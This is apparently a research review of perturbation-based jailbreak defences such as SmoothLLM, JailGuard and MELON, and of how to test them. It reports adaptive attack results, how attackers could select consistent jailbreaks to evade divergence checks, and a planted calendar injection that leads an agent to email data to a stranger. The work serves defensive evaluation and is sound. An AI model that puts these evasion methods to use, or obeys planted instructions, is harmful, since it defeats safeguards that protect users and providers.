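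Lin and colleagues report that in exploratory experiments they could always find noise that made the model refuse a jailbreak. But the finished defence detected only 65% of AutoDAN-Turbo's successful prompts on Vicuna, 68% on Llama 2 and 52% on Qwen2.5, even though the attacker had not adapted to it. The other prompts still worked under every disturbance the defence tried within its budget.

This is a demanding test of consistency. With 50 independent attempts, a jailbreak would need about a 98.6% chance of surviving each one to have an even chance of escaping. The real attempts aren't independent, because the defence pushes the embedding in directions that have exposed other jailbreaks, and it may have missed these prompts' weak points. Even so, a third to a half of AutoDAN-Turbo's successful prompts were stable enough to escape, although nobody had selected them for stability.

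The researchers also tried a version of the search on two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, whose embeddings they could not access, so they converted noise found on another model into changes of wording. This version detected 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo's jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini 2.5, but the attacks were not adapted to the defence. None of the adaptive tests described here used a model more recent than Qwen2.5, so we don't know how well these defences would withstand informed attackers on current systems.

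### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Attackers who know about a defence can still use prompts made without that knowledge. Apart from chance, their success rate should therefore be at least as high as in an ordinary test, but in several published results it is lower.

Some of the differences are small enough to ignore. In tests by Lin and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate against SmoothLLM on Qwen2.5 fell from 53% to 49% when they ran the attack directly against the defence.

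Some differences between the results of replayed and direct attacks are too large for chance to explain. In Ji and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, replayed PAIR prompts beat SmoothLLM on 36% of requests and SemanticSmooth on 24%, but PAIR succeeded on only 4% and 2% when it ran directly against the defences. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests in the replay test but only 16% in the direct test. The two experiments must therefore have differed in some other respect, perhaps in how long PAIR searched or how the researchers selected the prompts. An informed attacker could have used the replayed prompts, so 36% and 24% are better estimates of the risk than 4% and 2%.

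A low success rate for "adaptive attacks" may reflect a poor attack rather than a strong defence, so the higher of the two rates is the one to use.

### Which defences have failed?

For each defence, the table lists the highest success rate of any attack run directly against it. All of these rates come from tests on Vicuna, the least resistant of the target models.

| Defence | Highest success rate | Attack |
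|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 78% with insertions, 63% in a separate test | AutoDAN, PAIR |
| Single paraphrase | 70% | PAIR |
| RESTA | 48% | AutoDAN-Turbo |
| SemanticSmooth | 42% | AutoDAN |
| Search for a refusal | 33% | AutoDAN-Turbo |
| DR-Smoothing | 22% | PAIR |
| JailGuard | no published test found | none |

SmoothLLM and the single paraphrase can fairly be called broken for reworded requests, since on some models they barely reduced the attack's success. RESTA and SemanticSmooth offered more protection but still let through more than 40% of requests in their worst cases. The search for a refusal and DR-Smoothing did best, but only their developers tested them, and DR-Smoothing is at the bottom of the list because it was not tested against AutoDAN-Turbo. None of the defences has clearly survived a serious attempt to break it. SmoothLLM came closest by resisting the modified GCG, but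 that result covers only gibberish suffixes.

JailGuard is harder to judge because its published results come from a fixed set of attacks. SmoothLLM's failures don't directly apply to it either, since JailGuard usually needs only one refusal to flag a prompt.

The closest comparison to JailGuard is the search for a single refusal, which sets a similar standard. PAIR almost never met that standard, but AutoDAN-Turbo met it fairly often. JailGuard makes only eight variants and doesn't search for the changes most likely to cause a refusal, so it may be easier to get past. But it also changes the prompt's wording and can flag harmful answers that differ too much from one another, which may make it harder. Without a direct test, we can't tell which of these differences matters more.

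## Do the failures of other defences carry over?

The failures of other defences probably carry over, at least in part. Researchers have repeatedly beaten defences that relied on some feature of earlier attacks, including image defences built on the same idea as JailGuard. But they were altering pictures and sound, or attacking defences that check something other than consistency. Their results are good reason to doubt JailGuard, but they don't show how hard it would be to find a jailbreak consistent enough to pass it.

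### Random changes to images

An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. The alterations may depend on exact pixel values, so resizing the picture or adding noise can spoil them. Several research groups therefore built classifiers that randomly changed every picture before labelling it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the defence except its random choices. Their attacks completely defeated six defences and partly defeated a seventh.

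One of the six, by Xie and colleagues, resized each picture at random and padded its edges. Its developers had attacked it with alterations that worked on a small, fixed set of resizings, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the pictures correctly. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of resizings as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the developers' alterations suited the chosen resizings too closely and failed on others.

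Their own attack looked for alterations to the picture that worked well on average across many random resizings. This attacker needs to know which resizings are possible and how often each occurs, but not which one the defender will use. Random resizing had stopped earlier attacks because they were tuned to one version of the picture. It no longer protects the classifier when the alteration is tuned to the average over many versions.

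In the terms used here for jailbreaks, this attack searches for a high p, the average success rate across random variants. Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten out of ten random trials. An alteration with a p of 0.93 would pass that test only about half the time.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later attacked thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all the developers had already tried attacks tailored to their own defence, yet all thirteen defences performed worse than claimed. The table combines both papers' results for defences that change pictures at random.

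| Defence | Random change | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Resize and pad | 32.8% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Remove pixels or replace patches, then rebuild the picture | over 60% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Remove pixels, then rebuild the picture | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | Blend with other pictures | 57% | 44% |

The last two defences kept some accuracy, but little of it came from the random changes. The model used with Mixup Inference scored 42.5% with no defence, because its developers had trained it on adversarial examples. ME-Net's developers had trained its classifier on damaged pictures, which seems to have made the classifier itself somewhat harder to fool.

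Training on adversarial examples was also the most successful approach in the 2018 study. Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims for one model trained this way, which still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly. The image research shows that random changes add little protection once the attacker takes them into account, but it doesn't show that every defence fails.

### Detectors that looked for instability

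The closest image equivalent to JailGuard is The Odds Are Odd, a detector by Roth and colleagues. It adds noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the classifier's scores for the possible labels shift too much. It relies on the assumption that adversarial examples are less robust to noise than ordinary pictures, which is the instability assumption applied to images.

Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on a standard set of small photographs. They also tried an attack that averaged over the noise, but it rarely succeeded.

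Tramèr and colleagues worked out why. Some older attacks only just fooled the classifier, so a little noise could change the label again. Others made the classifier far more confident than it would be about an ordinary picture, which the detector also picked up. Averaging over the noise solved the first problem but not the second.

Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for alterations that gave the picture the same scores as an ordinary picture with a different label. This alone reduced the detection rate to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected ordinary pictures.

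Adding more kinds of noise didn't help the detector. Before Tramèr and colleagues added averaging, it caught 17% of the attacks with one source of noise and only 10% with ten. With ten sources, it needed different thresholds to avoid rejecting more ordinary pictures. JailGuard faces a similar trade-off, since extra variants also cause more false positives.

The failed averaging attack warns anyone testing JailGuard that a defence may still catch a stable attack if it measures some other way in which the attack is unusual. To evade JailGuard, the harmful answers would have to resemble one another about as closely as the answers to an ordinary question do.

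Hu and colleagues built another detector, which rejected pictures whose scores changed under noise and pictures that were unusually hard to push towards another label. Making an attacked picture more stable, so that it passed the first check, risked making it fail the second. Tramèr and colleagues still found alterations that passed both. On the small photographs, the classifier got every attacked picture wrong and the detector caught none of them.

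Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a consistency check for speech recognition. The defence, by Yang and colleagues, transcribes part of a recording and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. Like JailGuard, it looks for disagreement between a model's outputs. The attack produced the attacker's chosen transcript and passed the check every time.

That success rate means little by itself, because the attack could alter the recording as much as it needed to. The size of the alterations is more informative. The consistency check raised the median alteration from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536, an increase of about 12%.

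### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did a similar study of language models, testing twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The study searched for attacks in four ways. It followed gradients, trained a language model to write better attacks, had a language model repeatedly revise the most promising attacks, and ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence.

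| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate model as a filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
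| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

The twelve defences do not include SmoothLLM or JailGuard, and none of them compares a model's answers across random variants of a prompt. The study therefore provides evidence about how defences tend to fail, but it did not test perturbation-based defences.

Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. They tested the other ten against prompt injections, which may ask for something the model would normally do, such as deleting a file. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, so it may be harder to write one that keeps working across many variants. Still, both jailbreak defences failed almost completely.

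The results depend on the model as well as the defence. When Nasr and colleagues tested seven add-on defences with GPT-5 Mini, a model from 2025, automated search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time. But the search succeeded only 75% of the time with no defence, so the model itself accounted for much of the resistance.

People did better than the automated search. The researchers compared them on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. On each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 attempts. The comparison is uneven because many people worked on each combination and the search ran only once. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

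### MELON

MELON is the closest of the twelve to a perturbation-based defence, because it changes part of the input and compares what the model does with and without the change. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (*MELON*, 2025) designed it for agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools such as email or a calendar. It looks for prompt injections in the material those tools return.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free hour next week, and someone has planted an instruction in a calendar entry telling the agent to email the calendar to a stranger. MELON works in four steps.

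1. The agent reads the calendar and chooses its next action, but doesn't carry it out yet.
2. MELON runs the model again with the same calendar data. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
3. It compares the tool calls from the two runs, using a similarity score much like JailGuard's. It also remembers tool calls from earlier neutral runs, in case the planted instruction takes effect sooner in one run than in the other.
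4. If two calls have a similarity above 0.8, MELON stops the agent.

If the agent tries to send the email in both runs, the email can't depend on the user's request, so it probably comes from the planted instruction. A search for a free hour should not occur in the run without the request. MELON therefore reverses the instability assumption, because it relies on attacks staying the same between runs while legitimate actions change.

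Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 attack cases, using each of four standard injection wordings. MELON cut the attacks' average success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o, and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. The defence roughly doubles the number of model calls. With GPT-4o it also raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. According to the paper, all the wrongly flagged tasks asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source.

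Nasr and colleagues then ran an automated search against MELON with Llama 3.3. The search used no information about how the defence worked, yet it succeeded 76% of the time by finding planted instructions that took effect in the real run but not in the neutral one. When the researchers included full details of MELON, the success rate rose to 95%.

The two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues used a smaller selection of tasks. On that selection, even a standard attack that ignored the defence succeeded 23% of the time with Llama 3.3. The 76% result still matters for JailGuard because it shows that a search can find attacks that lack the feature a defence looks for, even with no information about what that feature is.

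The next table shows the search's results on four models. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injections. The number of attempts is the median needed for a first success, excluding cases where the search failed.

| Model | Success, no defence | Success, MELON | Attempts, no defence | Attempts, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 95% | 14 | 13 |
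| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% | 13 | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | 84% | 37 | 77 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 71% | 58 | 110 |

On the last two models, MELON roughly doubled the number of attempts attackers needed, but most of the attacks that would have succeeded without it still did eventually. In the human contest, it sometimes made successful attacks much rarer. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, for example, the share of submissions that succeeded fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But contestants could keep trying, and across all models they produced 69 successful attacks on MELON.

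MELON also has a mathematical guarantee with the same weakness as SmoothLLM's. It covers a version that uses many different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If attacks have an average similarity of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the formula gives at most about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing an attack with 100 neutral requests. (The paper gives a lower figure, which doesn't match its formula.) But the attacker can influence the average. If it falls below 0.5, the guarantee no longer applies, and using more neutral requests makes a miss more likely.

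### Could an attacker select for consistency?

The reason to expect JailGuard to fail is that the defences beaten in these studies mostly relied on features that past attacks happened to have. Filters checked for familiar wording, and training on known attacks worked best against similar ones. Attackers got past both the image detector, which checked for instability, and MELON, which checked for stability. An attack can do harm without either feature, so once a defence checks for one, attackers have a reason to keep only the attacks that lack it.

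Jailbreakers also have more freedom than the people who attacked image classifiers. In most of the image tests, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, whereas a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt.

But searching through prompts is harder than searching through pictures. An image attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts and calculate which adjustments help. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, and replacing one can change the model's answer unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable for this reason, and used them against only one of the twelve defences. The averaging method that worked well on images therefore can't be applied directly to prompts. SmoothLLM's developers tried something similar and failed, although their test had weaknesses.

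The other kinds of search don't need gradients, but they do need feedback on whether they are making progress. An attacker who sees only JailGuard's final decision gets very little. If a revision raised a prompt's p from 0.3 to 0.5, the prompt would beat SmoothLLM's vote often enough for the attacker to notice after a few attempts, but JailGuard would still flag it nearly every time. Attackers can largely avoid this problem if they can run the model and the defence privately and see the answers to all the variants.

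An attacker also has to do more to get past JailGuard than to get past MELON. With MELON, a planted instruction has to fail under one particular change, which the attacker can know in advance. A jailbreak aimed at JailGuard usually has to produce similar harmful answers under eight random changes, and then work again in its original form.

Attacks with several aims are often hard to carry out. Hu and colleagues tested their image detector with an attack that had four aims, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that any search could achieve all four at once. But Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with a simpler attack, so a failed attempt to meet several conditions doesn't prove that no attack can meet them.

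JailGuard's conditions may also be easier to meet together than they look, because a prompt could satisfy all of them if the model treats it as an ordinary request. The model would then probably answer the original and its variants in much the same way. This already happens with the mild requests that JailGuard missed. Such prompts should be much rarer for requests that the model is strongly trained to refuse, but none of these studies measured how rare.

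The precedents are therefore more worrying for defences that take a vote, which a jailbreak can beat with much less consistency. An attacker might need a long search to find a prompt that gets past JailGuard, but needs to find only one if it can be reused.

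## How should such a defence be tested?

A convincing test uses an attacker who knows the defence, searches for prompts that satisfy its decision rule, and keeps going until more effort stops helping. People also have to check the answers, because automated judges make enough mistakes to change the result. None of the tests described so far met all of these conditions.

### Decide what the attacker knows

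A success rate means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew. Reš and colleagues, who developed AlcaTRAz, a defence that inserts punctuation, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

| Level | What the attacker knows | AlcaTRAz's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-unaware | Nothing about the defence | 22 types of attack |
| Defence-aware | That some defence edits prompts, but not its exact rule | None |
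| Rule-aware | The exact rule, with the chance to search against the defended system | None, and no claim of robustness |

AlcaTRAz makes the same insertions every time, so a rule-aware attacker could work out exactly what text the model will receive. With SmoothLLM or JailGuard, the attacker would know the settings and kinds of perturbation but couldn't predict the random choices.

Reš and colleagues call the lack of this test a central limitation. The attack that best resisted AlcaTRAz was a random search for suffixes, and its median answer still scored 8 out of 10 for harm. An informed attacker would probably start with that method. Reš and colleagues also cite a 2024 attack whose success rate against SmoothLLM was mostly above 95%, well above the rates that Ji, Lin and their colleagues measured.

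Testers should assume by default that an attacker knows the defence's rules, since a provider can't count on keeping them secret. Testing with a fixed attack set still helps estimate how much everyday misuse a defence would stop. But after breaking twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers often design a defence around known attacks and then test it on similar ones. The defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

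The tester also has to say how much the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internal workings, those who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only its text. For a perturbation-based defence, the tester should specify whether the attacker sees the answers to all the variants or only the final result. An attack described as "adaptive" without these details may be just an old attack run on the defended system.

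### Attack the real system, then use fresh randomness

Testers should run the attack against the complete system, including the perturbations, the decision rule and the answer the user receives. With JailGuard, that answer is the model's reply to the original prompt. A simplified copy of the defence can help guide the search for an attack, but if the attack then fails against the real system, that may only mean the copy was poor. This uncertainty is the main weakness of the test in which Robey and colleagues adapted GCG to SmoothLLM.

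Once the search has found some successful prompts, the tester should submit them again with new random perturbations, because some will have succeeded by luck. If an attacker tries 200 prompts, each with a per-variant success probability of 0.3, nine or ten will probably beat SmoothLLM's ten-variant vote on the first submission. Each of those has only a 5% chance of beating it again on the next submission.

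Both results are worth reporting because the first shows how often the attacker obtained a harmful answer at least once, and the second shows whether other people could reuse the prompts. A tester who freezes the random choices throughout can't distinguish the two results. The attack may also fit those fixed choices too closely, as in the original test of randomly resized pictures, and make the defence look stronger than it is.

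Some randomness comes from the model itself. Setting a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Many of those differences may be trivial, but a divergence rule could wrongly count larger ones as effects of a perturbation. A simple control is to run the defence on eight unaltered copies of each prompt. If the answers differ as much as the answers to eight perturbed variants, the perturbations aren't adding any divergence.

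### Give the attack the right goal

The attack should be designed to produce a harmful majority against SmoothLLM's vote, and eight similar harmful answers against JailGuard's divergence rule. An attack that stops at the first harmful answer does neither, and may select a prompt that worked once by chance. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that no prompts work more consistently.

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if the result is harmful in all k evaluations. If each evaluation used a new random variant of the prompt, the expected success rate would be the average of pᵏ across the prompts, where p is a prompt's chance of succeeding on one variant. With k = 8, this average is the upper limit on how often those prompts would get past JailGuard. As k increases, the average falls towards the share of prompts that succeed on every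 variant.

They also report an experiment in which the search selected for consistent verdicts, accepting only prompts that had received ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The share of prompts that passed ten later evaluations rose by 12 to 30 percentage points, but those evaluations mostly tested the judge. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find answers that a judge reliably calls harmful, but not that the prompts would survive perturbation.

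Testers should let the attacker see the answers to all the variants. They should also replay older jailbreaks to check that the new attack is at least as strong.

### Measure each prompt separately

An average success rate can hide the prompts that matter most. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) estimated the success probability of each of 100 harmful requests to Llama 2, using 49 answers per request. The average stayed at about 20% at most temperatures. As the temperature rose, many requests succeeded less often, but others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, so more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

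Although prompts that work only occasionally matter when an attacker can keep trying, the main danger for a divergence rule is prompts with p close to 1. A tester needs many variants to identify those prompts. The next table shows the lowest values of p that the tester could conclude with 95% confidence if every variant tested drew a harmful answer.

| Variants tested, all harmful | p is at least | Chance that eight new answers are all harmful, at least |
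|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 79% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 92% |

A prompt that passes JailGuard once may therefore have little chance of passing again. To save money, a tester could try 20 variants of every prompt and then several hundred new variants of the most successful ones. The second set of variants has to be new because the tester chose those prompts for their results on the first set.

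Harm scores need the same treatment as success rates. With AlcaTRAz, 26.9% of answers still scored between 8 and 10, compared with 49.8% without a defence. Reš and colleagues also tested RA-LLM, a defence that randomly deletes parts of the prompt. The average harm score fell from 6.65 to 5.52, but the share of answers scoring 8 to 10 rose slightly, from 49.8% to 52.7%, which the average alone would not show.

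### What no successes in 100 trials means

If an attack prompt fails all 100 times a tester submits it, with new random perturbations each time, its true success rate could still be about 3%.

If an attack's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails in all of 100 independent trials is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when r is 2.95%, so 100 failures rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When no trial succeeds, 3 divided by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a success.

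A rate of 3% could still be a serious problem, because an attacker who submitted the prompt 100 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The result applies only to that attack prompt, against that model and with those settings. A different prompt might succeed every time. If the tester had submitted 100 different prompts once each, the 3% limit would apply to the average success rate of the collection they came from, so three in every hundred prompts in that collection might still work every time.

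The trials also have to be independent. Submitting ten prompts ten times each provides less information about the collection than submitting 100 prompts once each, because results for the same prompt tend to be similar.

### Increase the budget until success levels off

The number of attempts can change which attack looks strongest. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. The attack that made simple random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

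They explain this by how success probabilities vary across requests. If these follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, the share of requests on which all N attempts fail is roughly proportional to N^(−α). When many requests have a success probability close to zero, α is small and the attack improves slowly. For example, if α is 0.4 and 100 attempts all fail on half of the requests, 1,000 attempts would all fail on about 20% of all requests.

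Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This could save testers a lot of computing. But the method assumes that every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success, so it can't predict how an attacker would improve by learning from failures.

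Comparisons are also unfair when one attack gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The first attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers liken the unequal comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

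Testers should give every defence the same attack budget and include plain harmful requests as a control. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times at a very high temperature, Llama 2 gave at least one supposedly harmful answer to 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method had an 88% success rate, although the two experiments used different judges.

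A test that ends while the attack success rate is still rising gives only a lower limit on the risk. A flat curve is better evidence, but the search may just be stuck, so testers should restart it and try other methods. Nasr and colleagues' second lesson is that automated attacks can expose a weak defence but can't prove that a defence is strong. Even a thorough test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

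Some people object that attackers with unlimited computing power are unrealistic, because real attackers have to pay for their attempts and providers can close their accounts. Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how much it costs to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption. But they argue that this doesn't apply to a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break in a day.

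The reply is convincing for claims that a defence stops jailbreaks, but it is less helpful to a provider who wants to know how much a defence would slow attackers. JailGuard might be worth using if it made an attack take a hundred times as much effort, even if an attacker could eventually beat it. Testers can answer both questions by publishing the success rate at each budget, along with the number of model calls and the computing time. They shouldn't rely on account limits to stop the search if an attacker could run it on a private copy of the system, or if one successful prompt would work for many people.

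### Let people try

The third lesson is that automated testing can't yet replace people, because automated searches miss attacks that people find. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the participants together outdid the automated search despite limited information about the defences and limited feedback.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of any defence. They advise academic researchers to attack their own defences by hand, since developers often know best where the weaknesses are. Researchers should also publish their code and make the defence easy for others to try.

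Testers of JailGuard would benefit from seeing the eight answers side by side. They might notice that the model always refuses after one kind of perturbation, or that the harmful answers trigger the alarm only because their formats differ. If testers see only that the system blocked their prompt, a low success rate may reflect a lack of feedback.

### Check the requests and the judge by hand

Some of the supposedly harmful requests used to test jailbreaks are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 requests used in the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, including one that asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. They found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The researchers' own 83% result came from these 160 requests, so part of it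 probably reflects harmless answers.

In a test of a perturbation-based defence, a harmless request that the model would answer anyway can look like a perfectly consistent attack. Testers should first submit every request without a jailbreak, remove the harmless ones, and report separately on any harmful ones that the model answers in that form.

Judges make mistakes about the answers as well. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human ratings of answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. An automated judge had marked every one of these answers as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, judging by its counts.)

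The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The selection left out the easy refusals that the first judge had recognised, so the result doesn't measure how often judges are wrong in ordinary use. The test also can't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

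Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. Nasr and colleagues similarly warn in their fourth lesson that automated judges are themselves language models, with weaknesses an attack can exploit. For this reason, the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Perturbing a prompt can change how often the judge is wrong. When Robey and colleagues used up to four variants, they sometimes measured a higher attack success rate after changing 20% of the characters than after changing fewer, because the judge wrongly counted the model's confused replies as jailbreaks.

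Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors:

measured success rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly labels harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. Suppose a defence reduces the true success rate from 50% to 5%, and the judge's TPR stays at 90%. If damaged prompts raise the FPR from 2% to 15%, the measured success rate falls from 46% to only 19%. The defence would have stopped nine-tenths of the successful attacks, but the measured reduction would be about three-fifths.

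Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each attack, with and without the defence. If people can't check every answer, they should check a random sample of both the answers the judge called harmless and those it called harmful. Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the measured success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm are harmful. They also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request, because the judge may have flagged the first one wrongly.

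The judge that scores the test should be different from any judge inside the defence. Otherwise, a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a safe one could help an attack win the vote and then count as a success for the defence. AlcaTRAz has a related problem, because the same model guided the design of the defence and scored the results. Reš and colleagues used different prompts for the two stages, but they acknowledge that the defence may have adapted to how this model judges answers.

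### Repeat the runs and the judging

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis and colleagues measured this with four attacks, five open models and two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

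The judge's temperature had an even larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the success rates by 15 to 54 points. In the case with the largest drop, the share of jailbreaks that received ten harmful verdicts fell from 86% to 32%.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict from a judge overstates how often attacks succeed. However, requiring the judge to call an answer harmful ten times out of ten can understate it. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but the judge may then make the same mistake every time. Agreement with human ratings is therefore a better basis for choosing the judge's settings than stability.

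Results also vary when researchers repeat the whole attack with different random choices. Monteuuis and colleagues found differences of up to 20 points for most combinations of attack, model and judge, and 50 points for one. They attribute part of this variation to using only ten prompts, since one changed verdict then moved the result by ten points. But in an appendix they give the number of prompts as 1,000 and treat five runs of each as 5,000 separate trials. If runs of the same prompt tend to agree, the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow.

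They recommend at least three runs and ask researchers to report confidence intervals, the judge's temperature, and how many harmful verdicts a prompt needed both during the search and in the final test. For a perturbation-based defence, researchers should also report the number of variants per prompt and whether each run used new ones.

### Report false alarms, costs and repeated attempts

Tests should also score answers to benign questions, because a defence could stop every jailbreak by refusing to answer anything. In Reš and colleagues' experiments, the safety classifier Llama Guard reduced the average harm score from 6.65 to 1.30, much lower than AlcaTRAz's score. On harm scores alone, it would have looked like the best defence. But the average score for answers to benign questions also fell, from 8.62 to 1.10. Reš and colleagues warn that their own settings may explain this drop, so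 it may not apply to Llama Guard in general.

The benign prompts should resemble what people really ask. Reš and colleagues used 1,120 short questions from Quora, with no long conversations or programming tasks. A test of JailGuard also needs the prompts most likely to cause false alarms, such as open-ended requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Testers should use separate data to choose the threshold and other settings before the final test. They should then use the same settings for every result, because a provider can't combine the security of one setting with the usefulness of another. For example, Robey and colleagues describe SmoothLLM's loss of usefulness as manageable when the defence changes up to 5% of characters, but their results for two variants use 10%.

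Testers should report the number of model calls for an ordinary user, including any to rewrite prompts or judge answers, and the delay for that user. They should also report the attack's success rate after one, ten and 100 submissions, each with new random perturbations.

### Keep working attacks contained

A good test may produce jailbreaks that work reliably, so the testers need a plan for handling them. They should run the test on their own copy of the system or with the provider's permission, and the system should have no access to real users or outside tools during the test. Only people who check the harmful answers should be able to read them.

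Permission to test commercial models with harmful requests can be hard to get. Schwinn and colleagues left these models out partly because such requests often led to account suspensions. Monteuuis and colleagues left them out because the tests would probably break the providers' terms of service. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from open models, which may differ from the systems most people use.

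Human testers and raters should know in advance that they may read harmful material. Reš and colleagues warned their raters about this. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants volunteered after learning about the risks, and the researchers told the companies behind the models about the event.

Nasr and colleagues published their methods and some successful prompts. They argue that secrecy would be more dangerous, because people would keep relying on defences that don't work. That is a good reason to publish the success rates and enough detail for others to judge the test, but a weaker reason to publish a consistent attack in full, since anyone could reuse it. Testers can give working prompts privately to the provider and the defence's developers, allow time for a fix, and let other researchers check the results under an agreement not to share the prompts.

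## Can the defences be changed so that consistency no longer helps?

Comparing answers more strictly, with more variants, lower thresholds or heavier perturbations, catches more attacks only up to a point and raises more false alarms on benign prompts. It can't identify a harmful request that the model answers as readily as a benign one. Defences based on the request's content or the model's internal state can catch some of these requests. In adaptive tests, attackers succeeded on up to 22% of requests against one such defence and up to 7% against another, though the second test may have been flawed.

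### More variants or a stricter threshold

Extra variants give a jailbreak more chances to fail, but they also cause more false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 1,000 text items, JailGuard's default mixture of mutators caught every attack with 32 variants. But with some single mutators, such as synonym replacement and translation, adding variants eventually made JailGuard less accurate than the best version of SmoothLLM (76.9%).

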